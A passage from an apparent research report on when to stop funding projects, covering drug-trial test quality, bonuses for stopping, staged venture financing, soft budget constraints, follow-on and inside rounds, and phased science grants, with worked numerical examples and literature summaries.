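| Lenient test | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 25% | 1 |
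| Strict test | 6 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 25% | 4 |

The strict test looks more efficient because it leaves 24 drugs to develop instead of 36. But it loses three more good drugs.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that the quality of these tests matters far more than the number of drugs a company puts through them. In their model, each test changes the ratio of good drugs to bad ones as follows:

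ratio after = ratio before × (share of good drugs passed ÷ share of bad drugs passed)

Both tests in the table triple the ratio. When several tests are run in a row, their effects multiply, so small differences in quality compound. A test that passes good and bad drugs at the same rate leaves the ratio unchanged, however many drugs it eliminates. A company that halved its portfolio using such a test would save money but lose half its future medicines.

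Scannell and Bosley measure the quality of a test by the correlation between its results and what happens in patients. They find that when good drugs are rare, raising that correlation by 0.1 can matter as much as screening 10 or even 100 times as many candidates. This could help explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists and geneticists were working far faster. Companies could examine more candidates, but their tests may have become worse at predicting which ones would help patients.

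Rewarding candour can encourage a team to speak up if it already suspects that its drug will fail. It cannot help when the evidence is misleading; that requires better tests. Pangalos told Bloomberg that the data on an AstraZeneca lupus drug "looked amazing" until the drug failed in a late trial. Even a team that cared only about the truth would presumably have continued developing it.

### Paying people to stop

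Some companies have tried to directly reward people for stopping projects. A 2007 BusinessWeek article, reproduced in McGrath's *Fail Fast, Fail Cheap* (2007), reported that Merck's research chief, Peter Kim, was promising stock options to scientists who gave up on losing projects. The options were meant to reward the decision to move on rather than the failure itself. The article gave no evidence on whether Merck's scientists stopped projects sooner or chose the right ones to stop.

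A bonus for stopping is difficult to set correctly. Suppose a team will receive $90,000 if its drug succeeds, or $30,000 if it stops now. If the team cares only about the money, it will stop when it thinks the chance of success is below one in three. That is the right threshold for the project described at the start of this report, which breaks even at one in three.

Suppose another project also costs $4 million to finish but would pay $120 million instead of $12 million. It is worth continuing if its chance of success is above one in thirty, yet under the same bonus its team would stop at a 30% chance, giving up an expected gain of $32 million (0.3 × 120 − 4). The right bonus for stopping this project would be only $3,000. The bonus for stopping, as a share of the bonus for success, should equal the remaining cost as a share of the payoff. Companies seldom know the payoff in advance, and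 a flat bonus does the most damage to projects with a small chance of a very large payoff. A team may also fear for its jobs, and a larger bonus may then be necessary to persuade it to stop.

People can also exploit a bonus for stopping early. A team could propose a project that it expects to fail, then collect the bonus for ending it. It could run a trial too small to detect a real benefit and treat the disappointing result as a reason to stop. Or it could give up when the results are merely ambiguous. A manager would struggle to prove any of this without testing the drug further. Abuse of a progress bonus is easier to detect, because the drug goes on to another trial.

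Companies can reward good work whatever the result, which gives teams less reason to prefer one result over another, provided that managers can recognise a good experiment. In *Establishing an environment in which rigorous scientific inquiry is practiced*, a research leader describes congratulating teams that had performed well when their drugs failed, while dealing firmly with sloppy science. According to Tollman and colleagues, Bristol-Myers Squibb made team leaders' promotion depend less on whether their drugs advanced and more on how well they weighed the evidence. It was also considering reviews by experts with no attachment to the drug, which would make it harder for a team to present a weak trial as a sound reason to stop.

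A company can also let someone else continue what it has stopped. Lilly decided that the positive results of a Chorus drug for improving cognition did not justify larger trials, and offered the drug to other companies. AstraZeneca looks for partners to develop drugs it considers doubtful. If a partner succeeds, the original company learns that it stopped a drug that works, and patients still get the medicine. This only partly checks the company's decisions, because partners will choose the drugs that look most promising and leave the rest untested.

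## Staged financing as a way to make stopping routine

In staged financing, a backer releases money in instalments and decides before each one whether to continue, so funding ends by default unless the backer renews it. *Team Production in Venture Capital Investing* describes the practice as investing only enough to take a business to its next milestone. When a project has its whole budget from the start, anyone who wants to end it must propose that, argue with its supporters and risk the blame if a rival later succeeds with the same idea. If the money runs out every eighteen months, for example, the supporters have to make the case for continuing, and an unconvinced backer need only decline to pay.

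### What the option to stop is worth

Suppose a project needs 2 million for a first stage and 8 million for a second. It has a 20% chance of paying 40 million and otherwise pays nothing. A backer who commits the full 10 million at the start would lose 2 million on average (0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2), and should turn the project down.

Now suppose the backer pays only for the first stage, which shows for certain whether the project will succeed. Of 100 such projects, the backer pays for the second stage of the 20 good ones and drops the other 80. Each project is then worth −2 + 0.2 × (40 − 8) = 4.4 million on average. The average improvement of 6.4 million per project comes entirely from not spending 8 million on each project that would have failed. This is the value of the abandonment option, the ability to stop after learning more and before paying the full cost.

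Real tests are less reliable. If the first stage passes 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, 18 good and 24 bad projects continue, and the expected value of each project at the start is −2 + 0.18 × 40 − 0.42 × 8 = 1.84 million.

| How the backer pays | Second stages funded, per 100 projects | Successes | Expected value per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 100 | 20 | −2.00 million |
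| Instalments, perfect test | 20 | 20 | 4.40 million |
| Instalments, imperfect test | 42 | 18 | 1.84 million |
| Instalments, but never stops | 100 | 20 | −2.00 million |

A backer who pays the second instalment whatever the test shows again expects to lose 2 million. Only 2 of the 58 projects that fail the imperfect test would have succeeded, so continuing with one of them loses 6.6 million on average. If the backer continues after just under half of the failed tests, the project's expected value falls to zero. Paying in instalments therefore doesn't prevent escalation by itself, because sunk costs and worries about reputation can influence the second decision as easily as any other.

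The option is also worth more when the test comes early and costs little. With the same total cost and the same imperfect test, the project would be worth only 0.1 million if the first stage cost 5 million, but 2.42 million if it cost 1 million. In *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) looked for this effect by comparing investments from 2001–2005 with those from 2006–2010, after Amazon began renting out computing power, which made some kinds of company much cheaper to start. In the affected parts of the industry, venture capitalists in the later period backed younger founders, put less money into each company and were much less likely to invest in it again.

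Founders dislike having their money cut off, so some would prefer an investor who promises to pay for both stages. An investor who makes this promise gives up the abandonment option, and Ewens and colleagues show that the investor must take a larger share of any success to compensate. In the two-stage example, no share is large enough, because even an investor who owned the entire project would lose 2 million by committing to both stages. The project is worth funding only if the investor can stop after the first stage. However, the economist Gustavo Manso argues that tolerating early failure can encourage bolder research.

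### Staging as protection for the investor

Venture capitalists use shorter stages for some companies than for others. Gompers (1995) examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*. Investors checked on companies more often in industries with few physical assets, high market values relative to the assets on companies' books, and heavy spending on research. In these industries, investors have trouble seeing what their money is achieving and can recover little if a company closes.

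Tian (2011) found in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing* that investors located farther from a company used more financing rounds, left less time between them and invested less in each. This suggests that short stages partly replace visits to the company, although distant investors may also choose different kinds of companies.

Paying in instalments can protect an investor even when nobody doubts the project. In *Staged Financing*, Neher (1999) considers how an entrepreneur can renegotiate once the investor has paid. Suppose an investor puts 10 million into a venture in return for 12 million of its eventual value, and the unfinished business would sell for only 3 million without its founder. The founder can threaten to leave unless the investor accepts 4 million, and the investor would be better off agreeing. An investor who foresees this won't pay 10 million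 at the start, however good the project is. In Neher's model, early rounds create assets that serve as collateral for later, larger ones, so the investor can recover more if the founder leaves.

The prospect of being cut off also gives people a reason to make interim results look good. Cornelli and Yosha call this window dressing in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (2003). It can quickly make a test worthless. If founders in the two-stage example learned to get 60% of bad projects through instead of 30%, the backer would pay for 66 second stages per 100 projects, and the average project would have a slightly negative value.

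Cornelli and Yosha's remedy is convertible debt, a loan that the investor may exchange for shares. In an earlier version of the paper, *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Debt*, they explain that flattering results lower the chance of closure but raise the chance that the investor will take the shares, which reduces the founder's profit. Founders therefore have less to gain from exaggerating. An ordinary research grant gives the funder no claim on later profits, so it lacks this safeguard.

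### When nobody believes the threat to stop

Staging also becomes ineffective if applicants expect the next instalment regardless of what happens. The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe how state-owned firms in socialist economies could run at a loss because they knew the state would cover it. Governments may rescue firms because they dislike unemployment, but *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender who cares only about profit can also end up making such rescues.

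Suppose a backer receives applications for two kinds of project. Fast projects cost 4 million, finish in one stage and pay 6 million. Slow projects need a second stage costing another 4 million. Applicants know which kind they have, but the backer finds out only after paying the first instalment. The backer can then spend 2 million on supervising a slow project, which raises the chance of an eventual 10 million payoff from 30% to 70%.

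Supervising and finishing a slow project costs another 6 million and brings in 7 million on average. A backer who stops loses the 4 million already spent, while one who carries on loses only 3 million on average. Carrying on is the right choice under the continuation rule, so it is not escalation of commitment, even though nobody should have started the project.

But applicants can do the same calculation. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, applicants with slow projects gain privately if they finish and lose if the backer stops them halfway. If the backer announces that it will end every late project, they won't believe it and will apply anyway. With five fast and five slow applicants, the backer gains 10 million on the fast projects and loses 15 million on the slow ones, so it loses 5 million overall. If the threat were credible, the slow applicants would stay away, and the backer would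 keep the 10 million without having to stop any projects.

Dewatripont and Maskin point out that a lender who also takes the entrepreneur's private benefit into account will refinance even more readily. A foundation that cares about its grantees' careers is in much the same position.

Close knowledge of a project can also weaken a funder's threat to stop funding it. In *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2001) model research in which the only clear news is success. They say the model also covers research foundations renewing grants. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound idea has a 30% chance of succeeding in each year of funding, and an unsound one never succeeds. Each year costs 1.5 million, and success pays 20 million.

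| Year, if there has been no success so far | Chance that the idea is sound | Expected return from the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.00 million |
| 2 | 41% | 2.47 million |
| 3 | 33% | 1.97 million |
| 4 | 26% | 1.53 million |
| 5 | 19% | 1.16 million |

The backer should pay for up to four years and then stop. But in Bergemann and Hege's model, the researcher can divert the money to private ends. Diverting it produces no evidence against the idea, so the researcher can ask for another year. Success would end the funding, so to make honest work more attractive, the backer must promise the researcher enough of the payoff to outweigh that loss. As the idea's prospects fade, the backer needs more of the expected payoff to cover its costs, and too little remains for the researcher. Funding therefore ends earlier than it should.

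Bergemann and Hege then compare a backer who sees what the researcher does with one who doesn't. If the researcher wastes a year, the first backer may know it but be unable to prove it in court. The backer and the researcher both know that the idea is still as promising as before, so paying again is worthwhile, and the researcher can count on that. The second backer assumes that the researcher did the work, becomes more pessimistic about the idea and stops on schedule. In the model, the backer who sees less gets more value from the project. This is only theory, but it qualifies the case for close monitoring, since a backer who knows exactly why a project is late may find it harder to refuse more time.

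### Why several backers can be firmer than one

Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to divide the money between backers. Suppose the first backer has only 4 million, so a slow project must find a second backer for its second stage. The second backer can't see how carefully the first supervised the project. If it expected good supervision, it would ask for 5.7 million of the 10 million payoff in return for its 4 million, because 0.7 × 5.7 is about 4.

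That would leave 4.3 million for the first backer. Supervision raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, so supervising would now earn the first backer only 1.7 million, less than the 2 million it costs. The first backer won't supervise, and the newcomer can work this out. An unsupervised project is worth only 3 million on average, so the newcomer refuses to pay 4 million for its second stage. Applicants with slow projects foresee this and don't apply.

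The first backer stops because it lacks the money to continue, not because it has become more strong-willed. Dewatripont and Maskin note that what matters is how much a lender has available to lend, not its size. Similarly, the early-stage drug companies that Guedj and Scharfstein studied were more willing to start Phase II trials when they had plenty of cash.

*Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) surveys other ways to make a threat to stop funding credible. In a model by Haizhou Huang and Chenggang Xu, two investors each hold private information about which of two plans would rescue a late project. Each investor gains more from one plan exactly when its own information favours the other plan, so neither can trust the other's report. They may do better to close the project than to choose a plan at random. This makes the threat credible only if the investors are independent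 and know different things. Several foundations that share notes and follow the same lead funder would behave much like a single backer.

A single backer can also be firm about stopping a project if it has better uses for the money. In another model in the survey, by Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland, a bank with good new applicants will drop a late project even when finishing it would be profitable, because the new projects would earn more. Having better alternatives corresponds to a high value of *A* in the continuation rule. A funder with many strong proposals waiting can therefore make a more believable threat to stop a project than one that struggles to spend its budget.

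Backers who can't stop projects later have to choose more carefully at the start. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Yingyi Qian and Xu in which researchers discover only during the work that their project will be expensive. If they expect the backer to refuse them more money, they give up at once. A backer that can't refuse must rely on committees and experts to screen out expensive projects beforehand. Such screening works reasonably well where the science is settled, as in Soviet aerospace, and badly where it is new, as in early Soviet computing.

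However, dividing the money can deter people from proposing slow projects, including some of the best. Dewatripont and Maskin extend their model by letting able entrepreneurs choose between a quick, moderately profitable project and a slow, very profitable one. If lenders are small, able entrepreneurs expect to lose funding before a slow project finishes, so they choose the quick one. Lenders then have no reason to become larger, since the only slow projects on offer are bad ones. The same market could instead settle on large lenders and slow, very profitable projects. Lenders would lose money on some bad projects, but the good ones would more than cover the losses, and everyone would be at least as well off. Short milestones could have a similar effect on research, since people who must show progress every year will tend to propose work that produces results quickly.

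### Good projects that run out of money

A project can pass its test and still fail to get its second instalment, because the next investor may have lost money elsewhere or funding may have become scarce across the whole market. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf study what they call financing risk, a forecast that future funding will be limited.

In the two-stage example with the imperfect test, a one-in-five chance that the second instalment fails to arrive for unrelated reasons cuts the project's value from 1.84 million to 1.07 million. If that chance rises above 48%, the project isn't worth starting. The risk also accumulates over a long project. If each new round has a 10% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, a project that needs four more rounds has a 66% chance of getting them all, and one that needs ten has a 35% chance.

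A backer can protect a project by paying more at the start, but that weakens the option to abandon it. In the example, paying for both stages at once removes the financing risk but brings the value back to minus 2 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that financing risk does the most harm to innovative ventures, because the option to stop is worth most to them. Investors respond by choosing less innovative companies. The published version of *Financing Risk and Innovation* suggests that extremely novel technologies may need a period when money is plentiful to get through their early years.

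The need to find a new investor thus makes the threat to end a bad project believable, but it also sometimes ends good projects. Parry (2025), in *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, estimated the size of both effects using 11,030 American companies that first raised venture capital between 2005 and 2015. In Parry's model, founders may hide failure so that they can keep spending, and investors pay in stages to limit the loss. Each time the money runs out, a company must search for a new investor, and it may have to close before finding one.

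Parry estimates that about 40% of these companies closed while they were still worth continuing. With more funding, half of those would have been bought or grown into independent businesses, for example by selling shares to the public. By this estimate, about 20 in every 100 companies were false stops, and more funding would have raised the success rate from 30% to 50%.

There are also false continuations, companies that keep operating when they should already have shut down. At any given moment, they make up about 12% of the companies still spending money from their last round. Investors contribute to this by providing longer funding to protect companies from having to search for funding again, because some of that money goes to companies that have already failed. In 2008 the venture capital firm Sequoia advised its companies to raise as much as they could. The 40% and 12% figures aren't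 directly comparable, because the 40% covers companies' whole lives and the 12% is a snapshot.

The 40% figure is probably too high. Nobody records why a start-up failed, so Parry infers the reason from the number, size and timing of its funding rounds. The model assumes that investors can recognise a project that has already failed and won't fund it, so every company that closes while looking for money counts as viable. It also assumes that a company's prospects stay the same within each stage until a decisive result arrives, whereas in Bergemann and Hege's model a long wait without success makes success look less likely. Some of the investors who refused to provide more money may therefore have been right. In its favour, the model closely reproduces the shares of companies that were bought or became independent, even though Parry didn't use those shares to fit it.

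Founders' ability to hide failure and their need to search for money make each other worse. Parry estimates that 4.9% of funded companies grow into independent businesses, and that 11% would do so if neither problem existed. If founders couldn't hide failure but still had to search for money, the share would be about 9.4%. Investors could then safely pay for longer stages, because they would get the unspent money back as soon as a project failed. Candour about bad projects would help many good ones survive, which is a stronger reason to reward it than the money saved on the failures alone.

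Slow projects with few potential buyers suffer most. Parry estimates that without these problems, software and internet companies would make up 53% of American companies with venture backing instead of 61%, and more of the money would go to science-based companies. British companies also find it harder than American ones to raise their next round. A viable British company has a 43% chance of shutting down during an early search for funding, compared with 20% for an American one, although Parry finds no clear difference in the quality of the projects.

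One remedy is to start fewer projects and keep more money for those that do well. In Parry's simulation, moving 5% of British venture funding from early to late rounds raised the number of companies that grew into independent businesses by 15%, while the number bought before their product was ready fell by 9%. But a backer known to hold a reserve can also afford to give in to requests for more money. On Dewatripont and Maskin's reasoning, the reserve is safer if someone other than the project's first backer controls it, or if enough good projects compete for it that refusing a late one is plainly the better choice.

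## Venture capitalists and follow-on rounds

Venture capitalists invest in stages and own part of each company they fund. When a company needs more money, its existing investors can take part in a follow-on round, leave the round to others or let the company close. Venture capitalists make this decision many times a year. If experience and a financial stake were enough to prevent escalation, it should be rare among them.

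Fred Wilson, who has worked in venture capital since the 1980s, has described his own escalation of commitment on his blog, AVC. In *MBA Mondays Reblog*, he writes that when his firm has invested again to protect money it had already put in, the new investment has usually been marginal or bad. In *On Getting An Outside Lead* (2014), he calls supporting companies for too long "my signature failure" and says he has done it more than ten times.

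### What American investors did

*Throwing good money after bad?* (Guler, 2007) combined a qualitative study of how venture capital firms decide with data on American venture capital investments from 1989 to 2004. Firms became less likely to stop funding a company as they took part in more rounds, even though the expected returns were falling.

Guler compared the rate at which investors stop funding companies with the rate at which companies succeed, and found that both fell over successive rounds. An investor who learns something about a company in each round should instead stop more often as success becomes less likely.

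This pattern suggests escalation but doesn't prove it, because investing can still make sense at a lower chance of success if the company needs less money. Suppose that after one round a company has a 30% chance of paying 50 million and needs another 12 million. Continuing is worth 3 million. After four rounds the chance has dropped to 20%, but the company needs only 2 million more, so continuing is worth 8 million and the investor should be less willing to stop.

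The mix of companies also changes in later rounds. Obvious failures tend to close after a round or two, and obvious successes soon find a buyer or go public. The companies still raising money after several rounds are mostly slow to do either, so both rates could fall even if investors made no mistakes.

In the qualitative part of the study, Guler identifies pressures to keep investing that are unrelated to a company's prospects, which makes it more plausible that some follow-on investments are mistakes. These pressures come from politics inside the firm, from co-investors and from limited partners, the institutions whose money the firm manages. Venture capital firms usually require a committee to approve each investment, and they often invest alongside other firms, which gives them a second opinion. Guler argues that these safeguards against one person's bias can create new pressures. For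 example, a partner may hesitate to vote against a colleague's company because they may soon need that colleague's vote.

Individual bias probably plays a part too. In the dissertation *Venture Capitalists' Investment and Reinvestment*, 40 venture capitalists judged how new information would affect their willingness to fund a company, either before or after their initial investment. They rated the same good news more favourably after investing. Biyalogorsky and colleagues found a similar effect among people managing a fictional product, whose early enthusiasm influenced how they interpreted later results.

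Guler's dissertation, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, compared venture capital firms using investments from 1979 to 2001. The firms differed significantly in how well they ended investments in failing companies, but not in how well they managed successful ones. Firms with more experience and fewer spare resources were better at ending failing investments, and this ability predicted a firm's long-run performance. General competence is unlikely to explain this link, because skill in managing successful companies did not vary. The result for spare resources fits Guedj and Scharfstein's study of cancer-drug companies, in which those with the most cash were the quickest to start another trial.

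### Local and foreign investors in Europe

Devigne, Manigart and Wright, in *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making*, applied Guler's test to 684 technology companies in seven European countries. The companies first raised venture capital between 1994 and 2004, and the researchers followed them until 2011. The data cover 1,060 venture capital firms, as LSE Business Review's *Cross-border venture capitalists are less patient with under-performers* (2016) confirms, although the paper's abstract gives that figure as the number of investments. These firms took part in 1,618 rounds. Because several firms can invest in the same round, the data contain 3,445 investment decisions, of which the main statistical models use only 1,382.

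Domestic investors made 2,399 of the decisions, foreign firms investing from their home country made 568, and foreign firms investing through a local branch made 255. The researchers did not assign the remaining 223 to any of these groups. The models imply the following changes with each extra round that a firm funds:

| Investor | Rate of successful exit | Rate of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | −23% | −25% |
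| Foreign, investing from abroad | +13% | −10% |
| Foreign, with a local branch | +8% | −18% |

Devigne and colleagues conclude that domestic investors escalate their commitment, while foreign investors end their investments efficiently, even when they invest through a local branch. Guler found the same pattern of escalation in America.

However, the foreign investors were not clearly more willing to stop, since the three groups do not differ significantly in the last column. They do differ in their companies' success. The chance of a good exit fell over successive rounds for domestic investors but not for foreign ones. (The apparent rise for firms investing from abroad is not statistically significant.) So the foreign investors' decisions to continue matched their companies' prospects better, either because they were better at judging when to stay or because they had better companies.

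When one investor in a company stopped and another carried on, foreign firms were again no more likely to stop than domestic firms, but the companies they stayed with did better. Domestic firms and firms investing from abroad each carried on in about a quarter of such cases. Of those continued investments, 50% ended badly for domestic firms and 36% for firms investing from abroad. Firms with local branches carried on in about a third of cases, and 30% of those investments ended badly.

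Devigne and colleagues attribute the difference to social distance. A domestic investor often meets the founders, knows other local business people and depends on local firms for invitations to future deals. An investor from abroad has weaker local ties and less to lose by leaving. A foreign firm's local branch has nearly the same ties as a domestic firm, and its median distance from its companies was 81 kilometres, compared with 75 for domestic firms. But people from the foreign head office usually sit on the committee that approves the branch's investments, and they may care less about disappointing a founder they have seldom met.

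The European results and Guler's doubts about committees could both be right if a committee helps only when some of its members are outside the local network. But Devigne and colleagues had no data on who sat on any firm's committee. They relied on an earlier survey, which found that foreign firms commonly mix local and international members on their committees.

The alternative explanation is that the foreign firms chose different companies. Domestic firms typically joined in the first round, while firms investing from abroad typically joined in the second, after someone else had invested. The foreign firms were also more experienced. The median domestic firm had made 4 earlier investments, compared with 17 for firms investing from abroad and 78 for foreign firms with a branch.

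To check whether timing explained the difference, Devigne and colleagues repeated the analysis using only firms that had invested from the first round, and got similar results. Adjusting for a firm's total experience did not change the main results either. These checks make timing and experience less likely explanations, but the foreign firms may still have been better at spotting promising companies, and the researchers accept that they may not have removed every such difference. The evidence for a gap between local and foreign investors is therefore stronger than the evidence that distance causes it.

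The outcome measures are also rough. No data on financial returns were available, so the researchers counted stock market listings and about a third of company sales and buyouts as successes. They treated an investor as having stopped if it missed all later rounds, if the company failed, or if nobody had put in more money for 1,888 days (just over five years). In the last case they dated the stop to the end of that period, long after the investor had probably given up.

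The amount a firm had already invested had no detectable effect on whether it stopped funding a company, which counts against a simple sunk-cost explanation. Firms with more co-investors were less likely to stop. This fits Guler's account of pressure from other investors, but a company with many backers may also find it easier to raise its next round.

### Rounds without a new investor

When a start-up raises money, its existing investors can see whether a newcomer will pay, a check that a company developing its own product lacks. An inside round is a follow-on round with only existing investors. In *Inside Rounds and VC Returns*, Rhodes-Kropf, Ewens and Strebulaev (2015) found that companies were more likely to fail and less likely to go public after inside rounds than after rounds with a new investor. Inside rounds also returned less cash for each dollar invested. The strong relationship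 remained after the researchers considered escalation, mismeasured returns and a shortage of capital as explanations.

Escalation would produce this result, but so would adverse selection, in which outsiders fund the best companies and leave the weaker ones to their existing investors. Suppose that 100 companies need 1 million each and that a success pays 10 million, so funding a company breaks even at a 10% chance of success. Fifty of the companies are strong, with a 40% chance, and fifty are weak. Outsiders fund 40 of the strong companies and 10 of the weak ones, and existing investors fund the other 50.

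| Chance that a weak company succeeds | Success after outside rounds | Success after inside rounds | Inside rounds not worth funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 35% | 20% | None |
| 5% | 33% | 12% | 40 of 50 |

Inside rounds do worse than outside ones in both cases, but the existing investors make mistakes only in the second, and only if they can tell which companies are weak. Even then, inside rounds make money on average, because the gains on the ten strong companies exceed the losses on the other 40. To find escalation, a researcher would need to know what the investors could expect from each company they funded, not just whether inside rounds did worse.

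Broughman and Fried (2012), in *Do VCs Use Inside Rounds to Dilute Founders?*, studied 50 Silicon Valley companies acquired in 2003 or 2004. They asked whether investors used inside rounds to buy shares cheaply at the founders' expense, as in a well-known lawsuit where an inside round had cut the founders' stake from 8% to 0.007%. They found little sign of this. Almost every founder said the investors had looked for outside money first and funded the company themselves only when they found none. Companies that made a profit for their investors rarely had inside rounds.

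The investors also seem to have paid high prices. Broughman and Fried divided each company's valuation in its last round by its later sale price, and the ratio was higher after inside rounds. They suggest that investors may have wanted to avoid lawsuits. Optimism about a company they already backed, or a wish to put off admitting a loss, could have had the same effect. The ratio also rises whenever a company loses value after the round, so it partly reflects bad luck.

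An existing investor can have a sound reason to pay more than a newcomer would. Suppose a company will close unless it raises 2 million. If it raises the money, it has a 30% chance of being worth 20 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. The new shares would make up 20% of the company. A newcomer would pay 2 million for shares worth 1.2 million on average (0.3 × 20 × 0.2) and should refuse. An investor who already owns half the company would own 60% after buying the shares, a stake worth 3.6 million on average, and should buy them. The new shares would look like a bad purchase in a study of returns, even though the investor was right to buy them.

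This qualifies Wilson's advice on AVC to judge a follow-on investment only by the return on the new money. The investor should ignore the original price of its existing shares, which is a sunk cost, but should consider what those shares could still be worth. Investors can easily confuse the two because both make them want to protect an existing stake.

A backer could make it a rule to continue only if a newcomer will also invest. The newcomer has no earlier choice to defend and would lose its own money by being too generous. But it knows less about the company, and it may be unavailable for reasons unrelated to the company's merits. Broughman and Fried found that inside rounds, in which only existing investors take part, became more common when share prices and start-up valuations fell. In AVC's *In Between* (2013), Wilson describes a shortage of investors for companies that have customers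 and revenue but are not yet clearly successful. He says early investors often act as funders of last resort at this stage, and that his own firm will do so if necessary.

Parry estimates that about 23% of viable American start-ups are looking for money at any given moment. Some of them would close under a strict outside-investor rule, and Parry estimates that many good companies already close too soon. If a company can't find a new investor, that is therefore a good reason to review it again, but not enough reason to stop funding it.

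### Reserves, pay-to-play and standing by a company

Venture capital firms usually raise separate funds, each with a fixed life, and keep part of each fund in reserve for follow-on rounds. Late in a fund's life, new start-ups would not have time to mature, so the remaining money can go only to companies the fund has already backed or back to the limited partners. This may explain why Guler's dissertation lists limited fund duration among the pressures to overinvest. Devigne and colleagues argue the opposite, that an investor with little time left has less reason to wait for a struggling company to recover. Both effects are plausible, but the first will be stronger for a manager who would rather invest money than return it.

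A fixed fund also makes investors want to recover losses. LifeSciVC's *Sunk Costs Don't Matter in Venture, Until They Do* (2011), a post by a life-science investor, says that trying to rescue every troubled company has not produced good results. But it warns that investors who are tired of a company can overlook a further investment worth making, which may reduce a loss even when it cannot prevent one. It recommends that one partner argue for each such proposal while others challenge it.

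Investors often agree on pay-to-play clauses, which penalise those who do not take part in a later round. An investor who declines may lose contractual rights or see its stake shrink more than the new shares alone would cause. Suppose an investor's existing shares are worth 1 million, and its part of the next round would cost 500,000 for new shares worth only 400,000. Without a penalty, it would decline. But if others will fund the round anyway and declining would halve the value of its existing shares, the investor will pay, because it would lose 100,000 by paying and 500,000 by declining.

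Without such clauses, each investor might wait for the others to rescue a good company, and it could close even though they would all benefit from saving it. But the clauses can also keep a bad company going if each investor privately wants to stop and pays only because it expects the others to pay. An observer who sees five firms invest again therefore can't assume that each independently thought the company deserved the money.

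Investors also feel pressure to keep funding a company when no contract requires it. Devigne and colleagues quote Guler's description of an industry norm of standing by a company "even when the conditions get tough". A firm that breaks this norm may receive fewer invitations to join other firms' deals. In *Effects of venture capital social advice networks on escalation of commitment*, Birmingham looked for such influence among 294 firms that funded 498 start-ups, all of which raised their first round between 1990 and 1995. Some features of a firm's network of past co-investors predicted escalation. However, Birmingham counted any company that failed after more than two rounds as a case of escalation, and some of those were surely reasonable investments that failed. Devigne and colleagues also cite a 2003 article by Birmingham, Lowell Busenitz and Jonathan Arthurs on reinvestment as evidence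 that venture capitalists remain prone to escalation despite their safeguards.

Wilson considers loyalty to start-ups worth paying for. He writes on AVC that his firm had invested again in every company it had backed at the seed stage, usually the first small investment in a start-up. He thinks an investor who supported only one in ten would soon see fewer good start-ups. He admits that a few of these follow-on investments were bad, and says the firm deliberately limited the size of those it made for its reputation. A follow-on investment expected to lose 100,000 is not escalation if it brings in better opportunities worth 200,000. However, those opportunities may go to the firm's next fund, in which case the firm keeps part of the benefit of its reputation while the limited partners in the current fund bear the loss.

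Devigne and colleagues recommend anti-embarrassment clauses, under which an investor who leaves a company still receives a share of the proceeds if it does very well within a set period. These clauses could make leaving easier by giving investors less reason to fear a false stop. Devigne and colleagues did not test this idea, but it fits the finding by Nickel and colleagues that expecting to regret stopping can increase escalation.

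### Buying more of a winner

Some inside rounds happen because a company is doing well. On AVC, Wilson argues that investors make a worse mistake when they let a newcomer lead the next round in a company they already know is a winner than when they support a weak company for too long. A few companies supply most of a fund's profit, so a larger stake in one of them can pay for many failures. Investors with a seat on the board may see success coming before outsiders do. His examples are YouTube, where he believes Sequoia led every round until Google bought the company, and the online marketplace Etsy, where his own firm led the first two main rounds.

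Investors have recently used this strategy on a much larger scale. ION Analytics' *Venture backers re-up for late-stage rounds* reports that in 2026 investors were leading large rounds in their strongest companies to keep their stakes and their influence on the board. Coatue, an existing investor in the data company Databricks, led a round that valued it at $188 billion, up from $134 billion in February. In March, Sequoia co-led a $200 million round in the legal technology company Harvey, the third Harvey round it had led. It is unclear from the report whether new investors also took part, so these may not strictly have been inside rounds. But Mike Lederman, a banker quoted in the report, described several companies raising large inside rounds at increased valuations.

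An inside round, in which only existing investors take part, is bad news about the company or the market when those investors have looked for outside money and failed to find it, as they had in most of the cases that Broughman and Fried studied, but it may be good news when they have turned newcomers away. Researchers who group the two together will understate how badly the rescues turn out, and may wrongly treat further investment in successful companies as escalation.

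Investors can also escalate by paying too much for more shares in a company that is doing well. Lederman told ION Analytics that these rounds gave investors somewhere to put capital they were struggling to use elsewhere, a reason that has little to do with the company. Wilson advises founders who want an unrealistically high price to test it on the market. If the existing investors set the price themselves, no outsider has confirmed that the company is worth it, so the increase in the recorded value of their stake is not evidence that they were right to pay.

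## Phased grants in public and philanthropic science

Public agencies and foundations that fund science have no outside investor to check their judgement against. Most award a fixed sum for several years, let the researchers manage the work, and judge the project only when the money runs out and they consider a renewal application. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, describe this hands-off approach as typical of public research funding.

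In a phased grant, the funder decides partway through whether to continue funding the project. Before the work begins, the funder and the researchers agree on go/no-go milestones, which are results the project must reach before the funder releases the next instalment. A team might get eighteen months to show that a new battery cell survives a thousand charges, and receive money to build a full-size battery only if it does. This gives the funder the abandonment option. It also spares a successful team from writing a new application and waiting for the answer.

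A renewal application usually competes with new proposals, so a sound project can lose to a better one. A phased project often has to meet only its own milestones, so it can keep its money while stronger proposals go unfunded. A milestone gives the funder evidence about the chance of success, *p* in the continuation rule, but not about *A*, which includes what the money could achieve elsewhere.

### ARPA-E's quarterly reviews

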